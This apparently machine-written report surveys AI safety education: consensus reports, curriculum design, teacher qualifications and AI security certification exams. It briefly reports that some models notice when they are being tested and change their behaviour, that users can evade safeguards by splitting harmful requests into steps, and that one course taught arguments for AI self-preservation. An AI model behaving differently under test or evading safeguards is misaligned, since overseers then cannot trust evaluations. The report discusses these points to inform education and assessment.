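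However, people can agree on a research agenda without agreeing on the answers to its questions. Bengio and colleagues call AI evaluation an "immature field" in the 2026 Singapore document. One reason is that some models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Everyone at the Singapore meeting could agree that this problem is urgent without agreeing on a solution, so an examiner could ask candidates to explain the problem but would have no marking scheme for a question on how to solve it.

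The other consensus document, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to agreement on answers because it makes claims about how AI systems behave. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It presents several findings as established. For example, AI systems can discover weaknesses in software, and their results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict their performance in real use. Users can sometimes get round a safeguard by breaking a harmful request into smaller steps, and several layers of safeguards work better than one. An examiner could set questions with right answers on all of these findings.

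The experts leave larger questions open. AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those lost to automation. It is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, and how far practical obstacles still stop people from using it to make biological weapons. The authors warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, takes ultimate responsibility for it.

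The scope of the *International AI Safety Report* also changed within a year. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these four topics to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and to complement other bodies' work. An examination based on the first edition would have had to drop them too to keep matching the report, although nobody had shown that they mattered less.

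The second premise is therefore half right. Researchers largely agree on the main kinds of risk, the open problems and some facts about current systems. They agree much less about solutions, forecasts and what the field includes. An examination could therefore test whether people can explain the problems of AI safety, but there is too little agreement to certify that they can solve them.

### How computing fixes a core

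Computer scientists have had a similar problem with a fast-moving subject. For the CS2023 curriculum guidelines, three professional societies assembled a task force of 94 people from 17 countries, with a committee for each of 17 areas of knowledge. The committees published three drafts between May 2022 and August 2023, and outside experts anonymously reviewed the first two. In the summer of 2023, 182 educators from 30 countries answered surveys on whether every computer science graduate must know each proposed core topic and, if so, at what skill level. The committees then revised their lists.

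Kumar and colleagues settled on three tiers of topics. Every degree should include the "CS Core", which takes 270 hours of classroom time. "KA Core" (knowledge area) topics are for students who go deeper into an area, and "Non-core" topics are optional. The task force kept the CS Core as small as it could so that departments would have room to specialise.

The guidelines give AI safety no separate place. None of the 12 units in the AI chapter has "safety" or "alignment" in its title, and the closest is "Applications and Societal Impact". A draft of the chapter from ACM (2023), one of the three societies, allotted 11 core hours to AI, including two for that unit. The final version allots 12 hours, including three for the unit. The task force invited 11 outside reviewers over two rounds but received only two reviews of the chapter. Many students may not get those hours in a dedicated course.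 *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 60 percent of the 56 American computing departments that responded did not require an AI course for their general degree.

Cowit and his co-authors used discussion instead of ratings, holding 32 online roundtables with 202 experts for the Computing Research Association, an American body. They grouped participants by type of institution so that wealthy research universities would not dominate, and asked some groups what every bachelor's degree in AI should contain. They collected a wide range of views but left reaching consensus to a later series of in-person meetings.

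The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines features of both approaches. A coordinator sends a list of possible topics to a panel of experts, who rate each one without knowing who else said what. The coordinator then returns a summary of the ratings and the reasons behind them, and the experts rate the topics again. The rounds continue until the ratings stop changing or enough topics pass a threshold set in advance, such as 80 percent of the panel calling a topic essential. CS2023 was not a Delphi study, because the task force did not put the same questions repeatedly to the same panel. The Singapore organisers collected several rounds of comments but do not mention ratings or a threshold.

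Anonymity would be useful in AI safety, where a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one or a likely employer. A Delphi study can also show examiners which topics the panel failed to agree on. But the result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 out of 5 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while industry respondents gave it 3.57. Panels drawn from the two groups would probably produce different cores. An organiser could run them separately, add a third panel of people who study present harms, and publish all three lists. Topics that appeared on every list would have a much better claim to be a common core than topics chosen by one mixed panel whose members had moved towards the group's average.

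### A small core with replaceable modules

Weuts, Bleher and colleagues favour a modular curriculum, partly because regulation and technical abilities change faster than universities revise their courses. In AI safety, a stable core might cover the main kinds of risk, how systems acquire unintended goals, and why tests can mislead. Modules on current models, training methods and laws could change every year.

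A philosophy department's autumn 2023 course shows which material goes out of date. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, a forum post by its instructor, lists the readings for each week. In mid-September, students learned what AI models could do at the time from a textbook extract and two videos, on ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. That material was badly out of date by February 2026, when the second *International AI Safety Report* appeared and developers were selling agents that could carry out some programming tasks on their own. The October sessions covered why systems with different goals might all seek self-preservation, using papers that were already old in 2023, and students can still discuss those arguments whether or not they accept them.

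A credential based on a core small enough for everyone to accept may show little about its holder, since most of that core would sit at the "explain" level. An employer who needs someone to test models would care more about the module on testing, where methods change fastest and experts agree least. Unless the certifying body examined the modules too, its credential would not show whether the holder can do the work.

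Someone also has to keep the modules current. In its draft AI chapter, ACM expected rapid change over the document's ten-year life and left teachers to decide which advances to add. That is reasonable for a course, which a teacher can revise between terms, but it would not work for a common examination, because candidates at different universities would have studied different additions. The examining body would need a standing committee with authority to change the syllabus, and whoever appointed its members would control much of what the qualification meant.

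### Teaching the disagreement

The other remedy is to teach the disputes themselves. The philosophy course at Queens College in New York took this approach. It ran for 15 weeks, was open to students with no knowledge of AI, and combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of technology. Students read Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of very capable machines, and David Chalmers on whether a language model could be conscious. They also read a taxonomy of harms from language models and an essay on risk and responsibility by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society. They spent one week on technical alignment and read one paper for it, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

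Readers of the post soon asked about balance. One thought that nearly all the required reading came from the circle around the forum LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement whose members have done much to promote concern about AI risk. This reader mostly shared that circle's views, but wanted students to be able to distinguish three kinds of claim: facts that almost nobody disputes, opinions that the teacher holds firmly but colleagues might think crazy, and the teacher's best guesses. Teachers could make this distinction in any AI safety syllabus by labelling each week's main claims.

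A second reader recommended that the instructor "teach the controversy" with articles by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible. A third objected that good arguments should take priority over influential critics, and worried that assigning weak criticism only to refute it would feel like gloating. The reply was that LeCun is an expert and that his views are representative of the debate. The second reader was judging readings by their influence and the third by their quality. A syllabus based on quality may leave students unprepared for the arguments they will meet. Under a second copy of *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader suggested adding a philosopher's critique of the "singularity", the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, to go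 with the two papers on that subject. This suggestion meets both concerns.

Nearly everyone in these discussions accepted that very capable AI might be dangerous, so they mostly discussed how to represent people who deny it. Only one of the articles they proposed, from *Nature*, included the complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms. A teacher who decides alone which disagreements to cover will tend to choose ones that already interest people in the field. Asking a critic of the field to select a week's readings would be an easy precaution.

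This remedy suits a general course better than a technical credential, because students can be good at describing a dispute and still be unable to test a model. It does allow fair marking, since an examiner can ask candidates to give the best case for a view they reject, then have someone who holds that view mark the answers.

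## Who is qualified to teach AI safety

Two teachers can give very different courses from the same syllabus, because each decides how to explain views she rejects, which objections to take seriously, and how to respond to questions the readings don't answer. A standard for AI safety teachers could require knowledge of the subject, ability to teach it, or independence from anyone who gains if students reach a particular conclusion. A teacher can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others, so each needs its own check.

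### How to check each requirement

Universities usually accept a degree or publications as evidence of knowledge, but both are weak evidence in AI safety. A doctorate in computer science may include no work on safety, and someone with ten papers on interpretability may know little about governance. At present, an examination could test little more than whether a teacher can explain the main risks and open problems. A department could also ask two specialists with different views to read the proposed syllabus and question the teacher about it, which would take them a few hours.

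An employer can judge teaching ability by watching a sample lesson, collecting students' ratings, or finding out how former students perform in later courses. Sample lessons are easy to arrange, but they are short and candidates rehearse them. Performance in later courses is better evidence because it shows what students retained, but it takes years to collect, and few universities teach AI safety as a sequence of courses that build on each other.

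Independence depends on a person's circumstances, so it can change suddenly. A researcher who joins an AI company keeps her expertise, but she now has an employer whose products her students will discuss. A certificate from an earlier year can't reflect that, so teachers would have to declare at the start of each course who employs them, who funds them and whether they own shares in AI companies. Declaring an interest doesn't remove it, so on some topics a university may want someone else to choose the readings or mark the essays.

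AI companies have reasons to favour some conclusions, and so does a teacher who is paid by a foundation worried about human extinction or who hopes to work for an organisation that campaigns against those companies.

### How organisations choose teachers now

University departments mostly choose AI safety teachers indirectly. They hire someone to work on machine learning or philosophy, and that person later offers a course on safety. A university can plan further ahead, as the University of Florida did for AI in general. It hired more than 100 people with AI expertise across its 16 colleges and trained its existing staff, according to *'AI literacy is everyone's responsibility'* (van Oostrom, 2026). A committee there also checks that course labels match the courses' AI content, but it doesn't assess teachers, so a label is no evidence about the person teaching the course. The programme teaches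 AI literacy rather than AI safety, and van Oostrom, who directs the university's AI centre, wrote the article as partner content.

Outside money can affect which universities offer an AI safety course. Under the head teaching assistant's account of the Harvard course, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited professors and graduate students at other research universities to run their own versions and offered possible help with administrative costs.

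Barak and four teaching assistants staffed the Harvard course. Every project group had to meet with an assistant. Rinberg, the head assistant, met with most of the groups because he was the most committed to AI safety of the four, and he had to limit each meeting strictly to half an hour. The course also relied heavily on working researchers as guest lecturers. Rinberg accepts that Barak's connections made this easier, but thinks a similar course could succeed with less famous guests. The demands on Rinberg's time suggest that a university may find it harder to recruit assistants who know the subject than guest speakers.

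Short courses depend on facilitators. BlueDot Impact taught 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022, and says it trained 3,500 people in 2024 across all its subjects. In groups of about eight, that would be more than 400 groups, each needing a facilitator. The organisers of the course based on Hendrycks's textbook, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, tell prospective facilitators that the number of participants they can take depends on how many excellent facilitators they recruit. Any provider in that position will be tempted to lower its requirements for facilitators when more students than facilitators apply.

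BlueDot's requirements appear to have risen. In *Why facilitate?*, an undated page on its earlier website, AI Safety Fundamentals, it asked applicants to know the curriculum, speak fluent English and have worked in a relevant area, such as machine-learning research or public policy. Experience of AI safety research was an advantage but not required. In a later advertisement, *Facilitator*, BlueDot Impact asks for knowledge "that goes well beyond our curriculum" and experience of research, governance or building up the field. The pay has changed from £80 per weekly unit to $250 per session.

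Under the earlier scheme, facilitators trained for two weeks before the course began. Each week they spent two hours studying alone and two hours in a discussion that BlueDot's staff led. The training covered facilitation skills rather than AI safety, so BlueDot's check on their knowledge came at the application stage. Facilitators then received a step-by-step guide for each session, which they could adapt.

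BlueDot Impact checked teaching ability more directly for teaching fellows, who led several groups. The application described in *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* ends with a 30-minute interview in which the candidate runs a practice session with the interviewers as participants. Half an hour is a small sample of someone's teaching, but many universities appoint lecturers after seeing little more. A 2024 advertisement, *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, describes a 16-week post at 15 to 30 hours a week and favours people who have already facilitated a course or used active-learning methods.

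In its current advertisement, BlueDot also asks for "commitment to the mission", meaning helping humanity to cope with very capable AI. This is a sensible requirement for a charity's staff, but it makes participants less likely to have a facilitator who thinks the mission is mistaken. A sceptical participant may have to argue against both the readings and the facilitator.

BlueDot has less control over groups that use its material independently. *Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses 2026* lets local groups use BlueDot's discussion documents and facilitator training. AI Safety Collab, a programme that supports local groups, also supplied training and ready-made curricula in 2025. It reported that 63 percent of earlier participants completed the course and that satisfaction averaged 8.9 out of 10. Neither figure measures how well local facilitators understood the subject, and people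 who dropped out may not have given a rating.

### Teachers who work for AI companies

In his mid-course notes, Barak called his part-time post on OpenAI's alignment team "a potential conflict of interest". He knew OpenAI's methods better than those of other companies. One class, for example, covered the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Students wrote their own specifications, and Barak said their discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's. Few teachers could offer this kind of access, and some students enrolled for it, including Jay, who chose the course partly because Barak is an industry expert.

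One reader objected to the connection in a comment on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The reader supported teaching such courses at good universities, but pointed out that OpenAI's alignment blog describes developing systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The reader considered this at least as dangerous as creating mirror-life bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life, and worried that courses close to AI companies would dismiss such dangers and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies.

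Another reader replied that an instructor's closeness to OpenAI is not a problem in itself, provided the instructor tells students that working for a leading AI company is controversial and that many reasonable people think the companies highly irresponsible. This reader somewhat trusted Barak to do this, and was more concerned that people who are very worried about AI seldom get the chance to teach it because of how computer science departments select their staff.

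The objection is partly about what the course leaves out, and Barak's plans count against its broadest form. He scheduled material on catastrophic risks and on companies' policies for handling them, and he invited some guests from outside the companies. But a course can cover catastrophic risk without examining what the teacher's own employer is doing about it. The reply offers a better test, because an outsider can watch the recorded lectures and see whether Barak told students about the controversy.

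Neither reader offered evidence about how departments select staff. If the second reader is right, a ban on company employees would remove some well-informed teachers without bringing in any critics. Smaller measures would help more. Rinberg found, in an anonymous survey that 21 of 69 students answered, a fairly strong wish for more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. He used ChatGPT to summarise the answers, so the strength of that wish is uncertain, but a teacher could easily reserve the last half hour of a guest lecture for criticism.

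### Existing rules for university teachers

Universities already have rules about who may teach. The Higher Learning Commission (HLC) accredits degree-granting institutions in 19 American states (ACTE, *New HLC Faculty Qualifications Policy Impacts Credentials for Dual Enrollment Educators*, 2023). In 2015 it revised its minimum standard for all teaching staff, including part-time staff and supervised teaching assistants. Institutions had to judge teachers primarily by their credentials but could also consider "tested experience" (Hanson, *HLC sets new minimum standards for qualified faculty*, 2015). They had until September 2017 to comply.

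The rule in force until November 2023 required teachers to have a relevant degree at least one level above the course they taught, so someone teaching bachelor's students generally needed a master's degree. In programmes for the highest degree in a field, usually a doctorate, teachers needed that same degree. Teachers of general courses who had a master's in another subject needed at least 18 graduate credit hours in the subject they taught. An institution could accept equivalent experience instead, but it had to define a minimum amount and a way of assessing it.

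The Higher Learning Commission (HLC) replaced these requirements in *Faculty Qualifications* (2023) with a rule that each institution must maintain its own "reasonable policies and procedures". An institution may consider degrees, progress towards a degree, equivalent experience, a combination of these, or other factors. HLC's *Adopted Policy Changes* lists no later revision specific to faculty qualifications up to June 2025, though HLC has updated its guidance.

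That guidance, the Higher Learning Commission's *Institutional Policies and Procedures for Determining Faculty Qualifications* (2025), still defines an academic credential as a relevant degree one level above the level taught. Instead of 18 credit hours, a teacher from another discipline now needs a "reasonable amount of coursework", which the institution defines. Research or recognised achievement can count as equivalent experience, but years of classroom teaching alone cannot. Teachers who qualify through progress towards a degree must eventually qualify on another basis. HLC's reviewers examine the institution's policy and do not assess individual teachers.

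Colleges may keep the older approach of requiring a degree. Manhattan Tech's *Faculty Credential Levels and Minimum Qualifications* (2011) still requires teachers to have a relevant degree one level above the level they teach, unless the college or its accreditors accept equivalent experience.

These rules assume that a subject has its own degrees. Most people who study AI safety at a university do so within another discipline, so a rule that required a doctorate in AI safety would exclude nearly every current teacher. If a rule accepts a "relevant" degree instead, whether a teacher qualifies can depend on which department lists the course. Under HLC's old rule, a philosopher with a doctorate could teach undergraduates about the risks of advanced AI in a philosophy course without any further study. If the computer science department had offered the same lectures as a general course, she might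 have needed 18 graduate credits in computing. The current rule lets a university avoid this by writing a standard for the particular course, but it also allows that standard to be very weak.

HLC's rules could indirectly affect short-course providers. If a university gave academic credit for BlueDot's course, BlueDot's facilitators would have to meet the university's policy. Someone who had led 20 discussion groups could not qualify on that experience alone.

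In Britain, Advance HE, a charity concerned with university teaching, awards fellowships at four levels, from Associate Fellow to Principal Fellow. Applicants from any discipline show how they teach, assess and support students, and Advance HE or an accredited university programme judges them against a national framework. The law does not require a fellowship, though some universities expect new lecturers to gain one. A fellowship is evidence of teaching ability, which a degree doesn't test, but it doesn't show that its holder knows AI safety concepts such as reward hacking. Neither HLC nor Advance HE requires teachers to tell students if an AI company pays them.

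### Whether credentials predict learning

Three American studies give little support to the idea that formal qualifications reliably identify good teachers, though none concerns AI safety. If qualifications did identify them reliably, a new field would have a strong reason to create some.

Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, used six years of data from New York City schools to compare mathematics and reading scores in grades four to eight. They adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, family poverty, class size and other differences. Teachers in the city normally needed certification, the legal permission to teach, which required a year or two of full-time study. But the city could not recruit enough certified teachers. Of the more than 50,000 teachers hired between 1999 and 2005, 46 percent held ordinary certification, 34 percent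 were uncertified, and 20 percent entered by alternative routes that let them start work before finishing their training.

Kane and colleagues found no difference in mathematics between pupils of certified and uncertified teachers. Teachers from Teach for America, a selective programme for graduates, raised mathematics scores by 0.02 standard deviations more than certified teachers. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average.) The gap between the best and worst quarters of elementary mathematics teachers was 0.33 standard deviations. Teachers therefore differed greatly, but schools could hardly use certificates to tell them apart. The researchers concluded that performance in a teacher's first two years was a better guide than certification.

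The researchers couldn't assign teachers to classes at random, so unmeasured differences between pupils may have affected the results. The study also compares only people the city had already chosen to hire. Teaching Fellows, the largest alternative group, had given a five-minute sample lesson and passed a long interview, and fewer than 15 percent of applicants joined the programme. A system that dropped certification without adding another way to select teachers might do worse.

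Figlio, Schapiro and Soter (2015), in *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?*, followed eight cohorts of first-year students at Northwestern University. They tested whether students did better in later classes when their first teacher in a subject was on the tenure track, the route to a permanent research post, or outside it. They compared each student's results across subjects and allowed for differences between the later classes, so that neither a student's general ability nor an easy second course would distort the result. Students learned relatively more from the teachers outside the tenure track.

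Conversable Economist cautions in *Measuring Teaching Quality in Higher Education* (2021) that most of those teachers were on their second or later contract, often for three years at a time, and that the university employed them specifically to teach. The result is therefore weak evidence about a volunteer who leads one group for eight weeks. The same post describes later work in which Figlio and Schapiro found no apparent relationship between a professor's teaching quality and research quality, and adds that the top researchers were no worse at teaching. For AI safety, this suggests a department shouldn't treat an impressive list of papers as a substitute for watching someone teach.

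The strongest study design comes from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records for 10,534 students and concentrated on introductory calculus. All the calculus professors used the same syllabus and examinations, and they divided the marking by question, so a generous professor could not raise the grades of his own class. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, even if they planned to study humanities. This let Carrell and West measure how well each professor's students did in calculus and in later courses.

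Less experienced teachers without doctorates got better results in introductory calculus, but more experienced and better qualified teachers got better results in the later courses. On a scale that compares professors' effects with one another, associate and full professors were 0.69 standard deviations below lecturers in the introductory course and 0.70 above them in the follow-on courses. Carrell and West speculate that newer teachers may have kept closely to the examined material while senior ones taught more broadly. The effect on students was small, since a difference of one standard deviation between professors changed students' later results by only 0.05 standard deviations. The advantage of having a senior professor was therefore at most about 0.035 standard deviations.

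This is the best evidence in the three studies for valuing qualifications, but it does not isolate the effect of the doctorate. Professors with doctorates probably also had higher rank and more experience, and none of these was randomly assigned. The same study gives stronger evidence against relying on student ratings. Professors whose students did well in calculus received higher ratings, while those whose students did well later received lower ones. The professor with the worst effect on later learning ranked sixth in the ratings. Ratings of AI safety courses, such as Harvard's high ones, could therefore favour less effective teachers.

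AI safety lacks the right answers and standard sequence of courses that calculus has, but a large course provider could still borrow part of the design. BlueDot runs many groups on the same material but tries to match participants with suitable facilitators, which makes the groups' results hard to compare. It could instead assign some participants at random, have outsiders mark their final documents without knowing who led each group, and test the participants again six months later. The results would show whether a facilitator's prior research experience or facilitation training makes any difference, at least for that course.

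### What subject knowledge does not prevent

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, written by an instructor preparing to teach the subject for the fourth time, lists five likely problems. Most had not happened in the instructor's own classes, so they are warnings from experience rather than a record of how often courses fail.

Students may conclude that the problem is hopeless if a teacher describes the difficulties of alignment accurately but leaves out the people working on them. The instructor recommends covering current research, governance and the proposal to pause AI development. Students may also be baffled if a course moves straight to machines that threaten humanity, so the instructor begins with the history of AI and its competing schools of thought. A specialist who knows that history well may skip it because it seems obvious.

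Technically minded students may become more excited about what AI can do than concerned about its risks. Teachers can counter this with clear conceptual explanations, many examples and vocabulary familiar from industry. All of this requires them to notice how an audience is reacting, a skill closer to what BlueDot's interviewers look for than to anything learned in a doctorate.

The other two remedies show why independence matters even when no company is involved. If students ask why the course isn't about racist or sexist algorithms, the instructor advises explaining that such algorithms are a form of misalignment. Many researchers who study bias would reject that description because it treats their field as part of another. A student who asks should hear those researchers' answer too. To give students a next step after the course, the instructor suggests pointing them towards further courses,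 careers or activism. This is useful for students who already want to help, but a teacher who measures success by how many students join the cause has a reason to play down arguments against joining it.

### Five possible teachers

A machine-learning professor who is new to safety would easily meet a degree requirement. She could teach how models learn and supervise experiments on them, but like many academics in Field's survey, she may know little about the ideas behind safety researchers' worries. She could prepare by taking a short course and asking specialists to criticise her syllabus. She would also benefit from an assistant with a background in safety, as Barak did. Her department can observe her existing classes and should ask whether she does consulting work for AI companies or receives research grants from them.

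A researcher might have no degree but have published respected work on testing models. HLC's old rule allowed a university to appoint him if he met the university's threshold for equivalent experience, and HLC's current guidance mentions research and recognised achievement. The university should check how much of each joint paper was his own work. It should also watch him teach beginners, since Figlio and Schapiro's results give no reason to expect a strong researcher to teach them well. He would be a safer choice for a module on testing than for a whole introductory course, where he might spend too many weeks on his own speciality.

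An employee of an AI company may know about methods and problems that outsiders have not yet seen, though confidentiality may prevent her from discussing them. Her knowledge is a reason to invite her, and often to let her run the course. She should tell students about her employment and any shares she holds. Someone without ties to the company should choose the readings that assess its conduct and mark student work that criticises it. If the course is about whether governments should restrict AI companies, the university would do better to appoint another teacher and invite her as a guest.

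A philosopher's suitability depends mostly on what the course is meant to teach students to do. If they are learning to evaluate arguments, as in the Queens College course, a philosopher is better trained to teach them than most engineers. If the course promises that graduates can build and run a test of a model, she needs a technical colleague to teach and mark that part. She probably has fewer financial ties to AI companies than the laboratory employee, but she may have defended one side of the debate in print for years. She could ask someone from the other side to teach one session.

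The teachers with the weakest credentials are those who recently finished a short course and now lead a group for a student society. BlueDot's current advertisement would probably rule them out, but local groups make their own choices. They can still teach well if their role is limited, because experts have chosen the readings, a guide sets out each session, and BlueDot's training material can teach them to draw out quiet participants. The main risk is that when a question goes beyond the readings, they may repeat the course's view as settled fact because they have never heard another one. They need someone experienced who can answer such questions between meetings. Until they know more, they should not mark work that counts towards a credential.

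## Certification exams in AI safety and AI security

Several organisations now sell exams in AI security, AI governance or AI safety. Most of them come from other professions. CompTIA, ISACA and ISC2 certify computing and security staff, and IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.

The number of certification exams is growing quickly. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) covers exams from CompTIA, ISACA and IAPP, and three from GIAC. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, launched four AI certifications in February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *EC-Council Expands AI Certification Portfolio to Strengthen U.S. AI Workforce Readiness* (2026). Employers warn job seekers away from a certification "alphabet soup", according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026).

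### From a job to a set of questions

Suppose a certifying body wants to examine people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Its staff start with a job analysis. They interview a few dozen testers, list the tasks involved, and ask a larger group how often they do each one and how much damage a mistake would cause. The exam has the most questions on frequent tasks where mistakes would have serious consequences.

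After its latest study of this kind, for example, ISC2 (2026) changed the exam for its entry-level credential, Certified in Cybersecurity. It reduced "security principles" from 26 to 24 percent of the exam and gave governance and risk a section of their own, worth 17.3 percent.

ISC2 is also developing an AI security exam. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that 10,000 professionals answered surveys for the job analysis. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently. If the work differs as much as the descriptions, an exam based on the average answer may suit neither. By contrast, so few people test models for dangerous capabilities that one large employer's habits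 could dominate a survey of them.

The staff use the survey ratings to draw up a blueprint, which sets the number of questions on each topic before anyone writes them. Without a blueprint, writers tend to cover whatever is easiest to ask about, usually definitions. In the model-testing exam, 30 percent of the questions might be on designing tests, 30 percent on running them, 25 percent on interpreting results and 15 percent on reporting them.

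Practitioners write the questions, and other practitioners check that each has one defensible answer. This rule limits which questions an AI safety exam can include, because researchers agree on many of the field's problems but on few of the solutions. The certifying body then tries out new questions on real candidates without counting them towards the score. In IAPP's exam for Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals (AIGP), 15 of the 100 questions are trials, according to Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*. The certifying body uses the answers to measure how hard each question is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. If 60 percent of the best scorers and 65 percent of the worst get a question right, its wording probably misleads people who know the subject.

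### Setting the pass mark

Many certifying bodies set the pass mark by the Angoff method, which William Angoff of the American testing organisation ETS described in 1971. Each member of a panel of people who know the job estimates, for every question, the probability that a candidate who is only just competent would answer correctly. Staff average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. The total, which is the score they would expect from that candidate, becomes the pass mark.

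The table works through an invented example with three judges and five questions from the model-testing exam.

| What the question asks candidates to do | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise reward hacking in a description of a test | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Explain why a low score may not show that a model lacks an ability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
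| Spot test questions that were also in the training data | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Decide whether a difference between two models could be chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Judge whether a model knew that someone was testing it | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total out of 5 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 2.55 | 3.00 |

The just-competent candidate would get three questions out of five right on average, so the pass mark is 60 percent. A real panel has more judges and rates far more questions, but it calculates the pass mark the same way.

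The passing mark depends on who sits on the panel. Judge B alone would have set it at 67 percent and Judge C at 51 percent. They differ most on the last question, which concerns an unsolved research problem. Panels usually discuss such differences, look at how trial candidates performed, and rate the questions again. The discussion may bring the estimates closer even if the question has no answer that experts outside the panel would accept.

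If every exam has the same percentage pass mark, such as 80 percent, exams with harder questions are harder to pass. Many issuers avoid this by reporting scores on their own scale, so that someone who gets harder questions needs fewer right answers. The pass mark for CompTIA's AI security exam, SecAI+, is 600 on a scale from 100 to 900, according to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, but this does not mean that candidates must answer two-thirds of the questions correctly. The pass mark for the AIGP is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, which Open Exam Prep equates with roughly 65 to 80 percent of the scored questions.

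### Reliability and renewal

Luck affects every score, because a candidate may happen to know the questions that come up. Reliability, which ranges from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck), measures how consistent scores would be if the same people took an equivalent exam. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability).

If an exam's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91, the typical error in a score is 10 × √0.09, or 3 points. A candidate whose true level is 61 would then fall below a pass mark of 60 about 37 percent of the time. Halving the number of questions would lower the reliability to about 0.83 and make such mistakes more common.

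A reliable exam can still measure the wrong thing. If a model-testing exam consisted entirely of mental arithmetic, its scores might be very consistent, but an employer could learn little from them about who can test a model. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Content evidence shows that the questions match the job, and predictive evidence shows that people with higher scores later do the job better.

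The certifying body also has to keep the exam current. IAPP typically updates about 10 to 15 percent of each version of its exam every year, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. At that rate, replacing every question would take about seven to ten years, although IAPP can replace the most dated ones first. IAPP also revises the body of knowledge that the exam tests. When it published the first edition, it planned to review the document every six months. ISACA limits its exams to core knowledge that it expects to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, so they stay current longer but leave out the newest methods. CompTIA expects to retire the current version of SecAI+ about three years after its launch.

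Holders usually renew a certification by collecting credits for courses and events, without retaking the exam. The credits show an employer that a holder has spent time on the subject since passing, but not whether they would pass today's exam.

### ISO/IEC 17024 and the sale of training

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. The definition of competence given earlier comes from its latest draft. Under the 2012 edition, a certifying body must base its exam on a job analysis that it keeps up to date. It must also involve experts without letting any one interest dominate, and set conditions for renewing certification.

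The standard places the limits described earlier on bodies that both train and certify people because they have a conflict of interest. A company that sells both a course and the exam has a reason to make the exam easier for its own students, since a high pass rate helps sell the course. The standard also forbids the company to suggest that buying the course gives candidates an advantage in the exam, and trainers normally may not examine anyone they have taught in the past two years.

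IAPP, ISACA and CompTIA sell preparation for their exams, but candidates may study elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, created the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential with Northeastern University in the United States. TAISE candidates, however, must buy the training to take the exam, according to the CSA's *FAQ*.

This would be hard to defend in a certification because the standard limits compulsory courses, but it is normal in an assessment-based certificate. CSA's *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) calls TAISE a certificate in the headline and a "certification program" further down. TAISE won a 2026 trade award for the best professional certification programme, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*. It is a certificate by the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's definitions, because the provider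 both teaches and tests, and the result never expires.

SecAI+ has the clearest outside endorsement. CompTIA (2026) announced on 18 August that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited the exam under ISO/IEC 17024, six months after its launch. This means an outside body has checked how CompTIA makes and runs the exam, but six months is too short to find out whether people who pass protect AI systems better than people who fail. IAPP's study guide for the AIGP and ISACA's requirements for its own AI security credential don't mention accreditation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists an exam outside security, the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, as accredited under the 2012 edition of the standard. That exam covers designing and deploying AI systems.

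### Six credentials compared

The table compares TAISE, the AIGP and SecAI+ with three other credentials. ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for experienced security managers. ISC2's exam does not yet have a name. The Institute of Science and Technology, a British professional body for technical staff, has kept a register of AI professionals since September 2023 but offers no exam.

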